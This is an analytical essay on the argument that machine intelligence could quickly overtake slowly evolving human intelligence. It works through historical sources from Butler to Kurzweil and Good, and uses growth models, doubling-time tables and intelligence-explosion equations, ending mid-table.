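# Slow human evolution and fast machine growth: the argument that machine intelligence could quickly overtake human intelligence

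## The argument and the kinds of growth it compares

Since the nineteenth century, writers have argued that machines could overtake humans in intelligence because machines improve much faster. On this account, human intelligence changes only through natural selection on inherited differences, which takes many generations. This assumption is the Darwinian model of human intelligence. Machines improve within years, and each improvement builds on earlier ones. Because the argument is about the rate of improvement, pointing out how poor today's machines are does little to answer it.

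### The premises

In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion in two parts.

1. Human intelligence changes slowly. This is a claim about biology.
2. Machine capability compounds, meaning that it grows by a roughly constant percentage each year and the yearly gains therefore keep getting larger. This is a claim about technology.
3. A single scale fits both people and machines, so that "ahead" and "behind" mean something. This is a claim about measurement.
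4. Nothing stops the compounding before machines reach the human level. This is a claim about technology again, though the things that might stop it include money and law.
5. Therefore machines pass people, and soon afterwards they are far ahead.

The four premises don't establish the full conclusion. If machine capability compounded until it was just above that of the best human expert and then levelled off, all four premises would hold and machines would pass people, but they would never get far ahead. The full conclusion requires the compounding to continue well past the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defended that extra step in 2008 by asking how likely it is that AI would "cross the entire vast gap from amoeba to village idiot" and then stop at human genius (quoted by Shermer in *Apocalypse A.I*). This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the ceiling happens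 to lie at the human level, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

The conclusion also leaves open whether any of this would be bad. In a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher John Hawthorne divides the case for existential risk into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument from unequal speeds supports only the first premise.

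### From Butler to Hawking

Samuel Butler, later a novelist, read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after it appeared, in New Zealand, where he had gone to farm sheep in 1859. In *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, he traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. He contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the "slow progress of the animal and vegetable kingdom". He argued that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for living things, and a footnote, reprinted in the collection *Canterbury Pieces*, adds that human selection acts more promptly than nature's. He predicted that people would become "the inferior race" and said this was "simply a question of time".

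In the letter, Butler predicted that machines would surpass people "in the course of ages", but he gave no rate or date and did not claim that it would happen quickly. He thought machines would still need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, although he noticed that machines were already helping to make other machines. He ended by urging his readers to destroy every machine immediately.

Nine years later he put a fuller version into his novel *Erewhon*, whose narrator translates a treatise from a country that has got rid of its machines. In *The Book of the Machines* (1872) the treatise-writer supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and asks the reader to look at what machines have done in the last thousand. He fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines "are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine. He considers whether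 people might keep pace, perhaps with children learning differential calculus as they now learn to speak, but thinks this improbable. He wants people to check the machines' development while they still can.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this, and in between he had published a reply to his own argument. "Lucubratio Ebria", an 1865 article that also appears in *Canterbury Pieces*, says it is a mistake to treat machines as separate beings that might triumph over mankind, because they are extra human limbs. It describes a railway train as a foot that five hundred people own at once, and says a man keeps his memory in his pocket-book. Butler also presented this view in *Erewhon*. On this view, the Darwinian model still applies to the body alone, since Butler agreed that people without tools would advance no faster than other animals, but the body alone is the wrong thing to compare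 with a machine. If the unit is a person together with his tools, the human line advances as the tools improve. This reasoning works for an umbrella or a train, but less clearly for a machine that does the whole job without anyone operating it.

The modern short form of the argument comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking. In December 2014, an interviewer asked him about the new software that helped him communicate by predicting his next words, and he went on to discuss what such programs might lead to. He said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full artificial intelligence would take off on its own and "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete.

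Hawking put numbers on the contrast in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. He said genetic engineering might improve people, but the benefit would take about 18 years to appear. Computers, by Moore's law (the observation that chips improve at a steady compounding rate), double their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, they would double twelve times in 18 years and become 4,096 times as fast while the first engineered children grew up. Hawking thus allowed people a faster route than natural selection and still found it too slow. But Moore's law, as he used it, concerns speed and memory, and he moved from these to intelligence without justifying the step. A computer 4,096 times as fast is not necessarily 4,096 times as intelligent, and it is unclear what that would mean.

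Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* counted Shanahan, its professor of cognitive robotics, among academics with a "less pessimistic outlook". When The Sunday Post asked him how long the human race had left if Hawking was correct, he answered "a good long while". He saw no real prospect within ten years or so of anything like Ava, the scheming robot in *Ex Machina*, a film he had advised on. He thought there was quite a good chance of human-level intelligence within a hundred years, but said "it's not around the corner". But in TechRadar's *AI will likely match human intelligence in the next 30 years*, he put the chance of human-level AI within thirty years at better than even.

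So Shanahan disagreed with Hawking about the date, though Hawking had said only "not-too-distant future". Ben Medlock, co-founder of the firm that helped build Hawking's software, similarly said in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that the field has a history of over-optimism and that people should take talk of imminent full AI with "a big pinch of salt". The computer scientist Mark Bishop challenged a different part of the argument, its use of a single scale for intelligence. In The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*, he held that computers fundamentally lack understanding and consciousness. If he is right, and if intelligence includes those abilities, a machine could improve forever on the scales it does have without matching a person, however fast its chips became.

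### Four kinds of growth

How soon a slow starter catches up depends on both its current speed and the shape of its growth. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, exponential growth adds the same percentage, and super-exponential growth adds a rising percentage. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out like exponential growth but levels off at a ceiling.

In the table, all four kinds of growth start at 100 and initially grow at a rate of 10 units a year, or 10%. The exponential rate stays at 10%, compounded continuously. The super-exponential rate rises by one percentage point each year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and its percentage growth rate falls as it gets closer to that ceiling.

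| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 187 | 162 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | 448 | 252 |
| 20 | 300 | 739 | 5,460 | 506 |
| 30 | 400 | 2,009 | 180,804 | 757 |
| 40 | 500 | 5,460 | 16,275,479 | 904 |

In year *t*, the linear column equals 100 + 10*t*, the exponential column equals 100·e^(0.1*t*), the super-exponential column equals 100·e^(0.1*t* + 0.005*t*²), and the S-curve column equals 1,000/(1 + 9·e^(−*t*/9)).

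After one year, nobody could tell these curves apart. After five, the exponential and the S-curve still differ by less than 2%, which is smaller than any realistic measurement error, although only the S-curve will level off. By year 40, the exponential is six times as high as the S-curve, and the super-exponential is in the millions. Anyone who sees only the early years of a trend therefore can't get its shape from the data and has to rely on something else, usually a theory of what drives the growth.

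Doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, makes the shapes easier to compare. For an exponential, it is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate. At 10% a year, every doubling takes 6.9 years, whether from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million. In the linear column, the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 20 and the third 40. In the super-exponential column, they take 5.4, 4.0 and 3.3 years. On the S-curve, they take 7.3, 8.8 and 16.1 years, and there is no fourth because it would exceed the curve's ceiling. An observer can therefore learn more from several successive doubling times than from any single measurement of the growth rate.

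An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic axis because its doubling time is constant. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios rather than equal differences, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that doubles every 6.9 years therefore climbs by the same distance every 6.9 years, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. Taking the logarithm of 100·e^(0.1*t*) gives ln 100 + 0.1*t*, which is the equation of a line. On the same chart, super-exponential growth bends upward, an S-curve looks straight at first and then goes flat, and linear growth gradually flattens. A straight line shows that growth was exponential over the years plotted, but it doesn't guarantee that the growth will continue.

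Singular growth is an extreme kind of super-exponential growth in which the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. From the same start of 100 and 10%, the quantity reaches 200 in year 5 and 1,000 in year 9, and at year 10 the equation has no finite value. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop being true at some earlier point. That point depends on facts about the world and can't be calculated from the equation alone.

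### Three claims in one

People who discuss the argument often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that machines will overtake human intelligence, that they will do so quickly, and that growth afterwards will be explosive.

Machine intelligence will pass human intelligence under any kind of growth that is faster than human growth, as long as any ceiling on it is above the human level. If the human level in the table is fixed at 300, the super-exponential column crosses it in about year 8, the exponential in year 11, the S-curve in year 12 and the linear column in year 20. If the human level is 1,200 instead, the S-curve never reaches it. In his letter, Butler claims only that machines will pass people.

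How quickly machines would overtake people depends on the doubling time and the size of the gap. With Hawking's doubling time of 18 months, machines that started at, for illustration, a thousandth of the human level on some agreed scale would close the gap in ten doublings, or fifteen years. If they started at a millionth, they would take thirty years, so a starting point a thousand times lower adds only fifteen years. The argument hardly depends on human intelligence standing still. If people improved by 1% a year on the same scale, the fifteen years would grow by about four months.

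Even if machines soon match an ordinary person at a task, they may take much longer to match the best expert. The gap between those two levels is the human range. If the best expert scores eight times as high as an ordinary person, machines whose scores double every 18 months cross the range in four and a half years, which leaves little time to adjust. If the expert scores a thousand times as high, they take about 15 years. Yudkowsky's picture of the amoeba and the village idiot assumes that the human range is narrow on a very long scale. That may be right, but it is a claim about how intelligence is measured, and charts of chip speeds are not evidence for or against it.

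Explosive growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks, is a stronger claim than either. If a machine doubles every 18 months both before and after it passes people, its percentage growth rate has not risen, even though each doubling adds more than the last. Hawking made the stronger claim when he spoke to the BBC of redesign at an ever increasing rate, but his figures in the Financial Times describe steady doubling. Someone can accept those figures and reject the claim about redesign, or doubt that any explosion is coming and still expect machines to pass people within a generation.

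People disagree about how machine intelligence will grow. Some think steady doubling is enough to take machines far beyond people, even if the percentage growth rate never rises. Others hold a view that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, that machines will speed up their own improvement once they can do the work of the people who design them. Sceptics reply that growth will flatten as it meets limits, or that intelligence is made up of too many different abilities for there to be a single point at which machines overtake people.

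## The case that steady doubling is enough, and what the knee of the curve means

The case for steady doubling is mostly arithmetic. Its supporters estimate how much computing a human brain does, look at how quickly computing gets cheaper, and work out when an affordable computer will match the brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to develop it. Kurzweil also expects machines to improve their own designs eventually, but neither his argument nor Moravec's requires machines to do AI research before they catch up with people.

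### Moravec's comparison of computers and brains

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina makes about a million detections of edges and movements, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection. That comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (one MIPS is a million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so by this reckoning a computer needs about 100 million MIPS to match it.

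The figure assumes efficient programs that do the same job as brain tissue without copying it. It amounts to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec valued this at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth, in which case his estimate predicted a close match. But the check rules out very little, because nobody had measured that efficiency. If Moravec had put the brain at 10 million MIPS or at a billion, an efficiency of a third or a three-hundredth, respectively, might have looked just as plausible.

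The largest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target, but he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

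These doubling times were shrinking, so the growth Moravec observed was super-exponential, but his date doesn't depend on their continuing to shrink. In 1998 an individual AI program typically had about 500 MIPS, which left a 200,000-fold gap, or 17.6 doublings. The gap closes around 2016 if each doubling takes 12 months, in 2024 if it takes 18, and in 2033 if the pace slows back to 24.

Many AI researchers scoffed at such dates, since after half a century computers had barely matched insects. Moravec replied that the field had stood still for thirty of those years. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but AI researchers had to use cheaper machines and share them among more groups, so the power behind a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles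 across the country. He also noticed that particular abilities tended to appear at particular computing speeds. A program could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100 MIPS.

This is decent evidence that weak hardware held AI back, but weaker evidence that hardware was the only thing missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In the commentary on the 1998 paper, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if progress depends on the power of the median researcher's computer, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec held that McCarthy and others had tried to copy only the conscious surface of human thought, but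 that most of our intuitive intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

Hanson's question seems to me the right kind of pressure to apply, because people and ideas plainly count for something.

If hardware is only one of several things AI needs, Moravec's date is when cheap machines could match a person if they had the right programs, and those programs might come later.

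Moravec's own forecasts show both the strength and the weakness of the method. His earlier essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put the hardware gap at a factor of a million and concluded that engineers could close it in ten years. It also suggested that something much faster might completely replace evolution by random mutation and natural selection. By the mid-1980s he thought that matching the brain would take 10 trillion operations a second, and he expected a $10,000 computer to manage this by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement to 100 trillion and lowered the price to $1,000. This made the target a hundred times harder, but the date stayed at about 2030 because the price of computing had begun to fall faster. Moravec also noted that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 and passed 10 trillion operations a second for about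 six million dollars. This was enough to match the brain by his 1980s estimate, but it did not lead to a humanlike machine.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil tried to explain the trend that Moravec extrapolated. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of one stage to build the next. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so better computers speed up further improvement.

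His simplest model assumes that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers. If *W* is the knowledge, then d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, so knowledge grows exponentially. He then added that spending on computing also grows. This makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to spending, so knowledge grows faster than exponentially.

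The steady doubling depends mostly on the second assumption, which rules out diminishing returns because a computer twice as powerful always adds knowledge twice as fast, however many of the easy improvements engineers have already made. If doubling the power raised the rate of learning by only 41% (a factor of the square root of two), the same model would give growth in proportion to the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

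Kurzweil argues that limits apply to particular methods of building computers. Each method follows an S-curve, and when it levels off, another takes over. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found continuous growth through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The four past transitions support his argument but don't guarantee a fifth, and people who expect growth to flatten dispute that a new method will take over each time.

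Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion human brains around 2049. His figure for the brain is 200 times Moravec's, if a calculation and an instruction are roughly comparable. At one doubling a year, computers would make up that difference in less than eight years.

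Kurzweil's formula, fitted to twentieth-century data, gives 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations a second per $1,000. Under this formula, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. If it stayed at 1.2 years from then on, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2028 instead of 2023, and that of ten billion brains in about 2068 instead of 2049. Steady doubling therefore reaches the human level almost as soon as acceleration does, but the early dates for much greater computing power depend on acceleration.

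Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. He took passing the test to show intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. He has kept to these dates. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029. By 2045, he says, people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, a change he calls the Singularity.

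Moravec and Kurzweil both pointed to copying as a reason machines wouldn't just draw level with people and stay there. A person who learns French can't transfer the knowledge to someone else, but an engineer who has spent years training one speech-recognition program can install the result on any number of computers. Kurzweil added that electronic circuits are far faster than neurons and that computers remember facts perfectly. A machine that matched people at the things they do best would keep these advantages, so it would already be well ahead overall without any further doubling, though this doesn't show that its lead would keep growing.

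### A worked example

Suppose a machine scores 1% of the human level on some agreed scale, and its score doubles every year. Reaching the human level takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 years. For the first 5.6 years it scores below half the human level, and people are right to call it inferior. It then goes from half to twice the human level in two years.

Human ability may be growing too. Suppose a machine is *n* doublings behind humans. If its score doubles every *D* years and human ability doubles every *H* years, the machine catches up after *nD*/(1 − *D*/*H*) years. Growth of 1% a year means doubling every 69.7 years. In every row of the table, the machine starts at 1% of the human level.

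| Machine doubling time | Catches up if human ability is fixed | Catches up if human ability grows 1% a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 6.7 years | 5 weeks |
| 5 years | 33 years | 36 years | 2.6 years |
| 20 years | 133 years | 186 years | 53.5 years |
| 50 years | 332 years | 1,177 years | 845 years |
| 70 years | 465 years | never | no crossing |

The slowness of human evolution matters only if machine growth is also slow, because the length of the delay depends on the ratio between the two doubling times. If machine intelligence doubles every 20 years, human growth of 1% a year delays the overtaking by another half-century. If it doubles every 70 years, machines never catch up.

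In line with the Darwinian model, Kurzweil treated biological intelligence as "effectively of fixed capacity". He contrasted yearly doublings in computing with the brains of the most advanced mammals, which have grown by about a cubic inch every hundred thousand years. For a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres, Moravec's figure, that is about 1% per hundred thousand years. Kurzweil acknowledged that brain volume is a poor measure of ability, but if human ability grew at that rate, it would delay the machine in the first row by about half a minute. If human ability grew a hundred thousand times as fast as that, the delay would still be only five weeks.

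A stronger objection is that measures of skill often don't double when computing power does. Moravec's chart of computer chess shows ratings climbing from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences machines could explore rose ten-millionfold. That is about 23 doublings for 1,900 points, or roughly 80 points per doubling, and some of the gain came from better programming. Measured by rating, chess machines improved at a fairly even pace and never jumped from half of Kasparov's level to double it. If other skills behave like chess, exponential growth in computing still carries machines past people, but the change looks less sudden than in the worked example.

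### Why an exponential has no knee

Writers who expect a sudden change often speak of the "knee" of the curve, where growth seems to turn from flat to steep. Kurzweil defined it as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable" and wrote in 2005 that information technology was beginning to reach it. He told a story about a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. The owner returns a few weeks later, after the lily pads have doubled seven times, to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead.

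The lake does fill up, but the curve has no special point. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year equals 2^*t* after *t* years. Three years later it equals 2^(*t*+3), or 8 × 2^*t*. Moving three years along the curve therefore only multiplies every height by eight, so any ten-year stretch has the same shape as any other once the vertical axis is rescaled.

A printed chart of an exponential will still show a bend. Where the curve has slope *m* on the paper, the sharpness of the bend is proportional to *m*/(1 + *m*²)^(3/2). This is greatest when *m*² = 1/2, so the curve bends most sharply where it rises about 0.71 centimetres for every centimetre across. Stretching or squeezing either axis changes the slope on the paper and so moves the bend to a different year.

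For instance, take a quantity that doubles every year. On a square chart that covers years 0 to 10 and is just tall enough to fit the final value, the curve bends most sharply at year 6.7. On a square chart redrawn in year 20 to cover all twenty years, the sharpest bend is at year 15.7, and the curve looks flat at year 6.7, where it reaches only about a ten-thousandth of the chart's height. With a logarithmic vertical axis, the curve is a straight line and has no bend.

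The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson wrote in a comment on his own blog that, for almost any issue, the knee of the curve seems to lie in the recent past, and that anyone who plots the graph again five years later will find that the knee has moved forward by five years. People at any point on an exponential could therefore feel that they are living at its turning point.

### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

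Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, used this to object to Kurzweil's broader view. In "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay on his website The Technium, he wrote that the point where exponential growth appears to rise to infinity "will always be 'just about now.'"

Kelly's main example was Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity". It plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with the time since each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum had already extended this line to the present in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). He concluded that the Singularity should be "right on our doorstep, not 40 years away". Kurzweil replied by email that extending a plot with two logarithmic axes isn't valid.

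Kurzweil was right about that, but the reason also limits what his chart can show. A straight line on it means, roughly, that the wait from each event to the next is a fixed fraction of how long ago the first one happened. The wait shrinks to nothing at time zero, which is the year someone drew the chart. Moving time zero forty years in either direction, such as from 2005 to 2045, would not visibly shift events from millions of years ago, so the chart doesn't support any particular date.

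In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil said that these graphs were meant only to show acceleration. Even the acceleration is open to doubt, because people remember the recent past in more detail and may list more of its events. In his book, he had tried to address this by combining fifteen lists from different sources, all of which showed the same trend. But the lists' compilers were all looking back from roughly the same time, so they could easily share the same bias.

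His reply also addressed the knee of the curve. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and said that by "singularity" he had never meant a point of infinite growth. But he argued that smooth growth still transforms the world once it reaches a high enough level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew at the same rate, from 10 million nodes to 80 million in three years, and the consequences were far greater.

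This is a good answer, but it changes Kurzweil's claim. The figure of 10 million nodes matters because of facts about people, such as how many have to be online before a shop or a newspaper bothers to join them, and not because of anything in the network's growth. To say that technology had reached its knee in 2005, Kurzweil would have needed to know where such thresholds lay for technology in general, and he couldn't have learned that from the shape of the curve.

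The discussion resumed when Kelly republished his essay in 2026. A reader objected that a society can reorganise abruptly while the quantity driving the change grows smoothly, as some physical systems do in a phase transition. Someone who appears to have been Kelly replied, agreeing that such a transition could come "any day now" and admitting to conflating it with an intelligence explosion.

### Three meanings of "knee", and how much warning each gives

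People use "knee" to mean three different things: a bend produced by the choice of axes, the moment when smooth growth crosses some outside threshold, and a real change in the growth rate. A bend produced by the axes is not evidence about the future, so anyone who sees a bend should replot the data on a logarithmic axis before drawing conclusions.

Crossing a threshold is a real event, and steady growth makes it predictable if we know where the threshold is. Kurzweil's favourite example is the Human Genome Project. He wrote that in 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the genome and doubted that anyone could finish within fifteen years. If the yearly output doubles every year, a tenth of the work is complete after ten years and the rest takes a little over three more. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave in 2005, sceptics thought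 at year ten that they were being proved right, but the project finished on schedule. Anyone who had followed the doublings could have predicted this, because the length of the genome was known.

Nobody knows exactly where the human level lies. If an estimate of it is off by a factor of ten, the predicted date is off by 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years with yearly doubling. That is also about how much warning people would have if they began to prepare when machines reached a tenth of the human level. If they waited until machines reached half the human level, they would have one year.

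Machines also have more than one threshold to cross. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he expected the water to cover the peaks within another half-century, which allows for a delay of up to two decades after his date for the hardware. In this picture, the tasks machines master first give people warning, but only if people can judge how much more computing power the remaining tasks need.

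A real change in the growth rate is harder to anticipate. It appears as a kink on a logarithmic chart, and changing the axes neither creates nor removes it. For example, the computing power behind AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, then began doubling yearly around 1990. A forecast based on those thirty years would have been badly wrong about the next eight. The price of computers in general, which had been falling all along, would have been a better guide. Measurements of recent models are needed to tell whether AI capability itself has had such a break.

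A break also gives people less warning than they expected. Suppose a machine at 1% of the human level doubles every two years, so forecasters expect it to catch up in 13.3 years. After four years it has reached 4%, and its doubling time then falls to one year. It now catches up 4.6 years later, in year 8.6. Forecasters need perhaps two more doublings to be confident that the trend has changed, which leaves them 2.6 years to act when they had expected more than seven. A threshold and a break could also coincide. If machines reached the human level at AI research, they might shorten their own doubling time, and people who expect an intelligence explosion think this will happen.

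## The case that machines will speed up their own improvement

The trends that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated came from human engineers, whose brains stayed the same while their computers improved. People who expect an intelligence explosion think progress will become faster than steady doubling, because once machines do the engineering, each improvement also improves the engineer, so the next doubling should take less time than the last.

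### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the classic statement of this view in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early.

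The reasoning is fairly solid up to the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. If people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including its own design. Its successor should be a better designer again, and so on. But these improvements could continue forever without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next is 5% better than that, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original.

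Good's argument that machines able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion requires that the gains not shrink with each generation. The philosopher David Chalmers called this missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the tenth successor is 2.6 times as good as the original and the hundredth is almost 14,000 times as good. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the thesis as the central open question.

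How fast this happens depends on how long each design takes. Yudkowsky illustrated the point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron in the reactor led to 1.0006 new ones. Any figure above 1 produces exponential growth, but a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, so the reaction took two minutes to double. Without that delay, the same figure would have doubled it every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky was distinguishing between the gain from each cycle of a feedback loop and the time each cycle takes, not claiming that intelligence behaves like uranium.

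Yudkowsky used the same number to sort opinions about AI. If each round of improvement leads to less than one further round of the same size, progress dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. Yudkowsky himself expected a figure well above 1 and short delays between rounds, because an AI could rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He also thought Good's starting point was far higher than necessary, because a machine doesn't have to surpass people at everything to begin the process if it is good enough at improving AI.

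### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on machine learning, gave an early account of how progress in computing might speed up. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that human computer scientists halved the cost of computing about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years.

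The simplest way to continue this reasoning is to suppose that every further doubling of computing power doubles the researchers' speed, and so halves the time to the next doubling. The first doubling then takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

The sum never exceeds four, however many terms it has, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The tenth doubling takes only a day and a half, and by the end of it computing power has grown about a thousandfold. No factory could build new chips at that pace, so something would have to interrupt the series well before year four.

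Yudkowsky did the same calculation with a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months, so that computing power becomes infinite after 36 months. He called this version "fully naive" and expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, but he thought it contained an important hint. He had once asked Kurzweil why a chart of future computing power kept to the same trend even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky objected that the pace of chip-making depends on the engineers, not on calendar time. If people working at a constant speed can double computing power every 18 months, faster engineers should do it sooner. Kurzweil's trend would hold only if the problems got harder at the same rate as the engineers got better, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that.

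Solomonoff's own model also includes money. Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the yearly spending on artificial researchers. The model has two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173*c*

In the first equation, the community grows faster as each dollar buys more computing. In the second, the percentage growth rate of *x* is proportional to the size of the community. When *c* is 1, computing power per dollar doubles every four years, and when *c* is 2, it doubles every two.

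For any positive *R*, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price (*R* = 1), this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21, less than five times as long as at *R* = 1.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He treated 10,000 such machines as equivalent to the computer science community. They would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and would cost $100 million forty years later. With modest spending of $10 million a year, his equations would reach infinity about 11 years after that. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but still thought a hundredfold increase very likely within those 11 years. He compared the effect to a single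 year that brought relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and large digital computers.

Solomonoff recognised that the model's critical assumption is its second equation, in which a community of constant size halves the cost of computing every four years forever. Like Kurzweil after him, he relied on new technologies replacing old ones, and he admitted that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

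### The growth equation

A more general equation allows for research that gets harder, or easier, as machines improve:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the capability of AI, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, *k* is a constant, and the exponent *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Doubling *A* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*r*, so the speed quadruples if *r* is 2 and stays the same if *r* is 0.

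Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *kA*^(*r* − 1). When *r* is below 1, this rate falls as capability rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, the rate rises with capability and growth is singular, meaning that *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. For any *r*, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

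If *r* = 2 and capability starts out growing at 50% a year, then after *t* years it is 1/(1 − *t*/2) times its starting level. It has doubled after 1 year, quadrupled after 1.5 years and grown eightfold after 1.75 years, and it reaches infinity at year 2. Solomonoff's halving series also has *r* = 2, with a starting rate of 25%. The table shows how long growth takes for other exponents, again starting at 50% a year.

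| *r* | Years to 2× | Years to 4× | Years to 8× | Years to 1,000× | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 1,998 | never |
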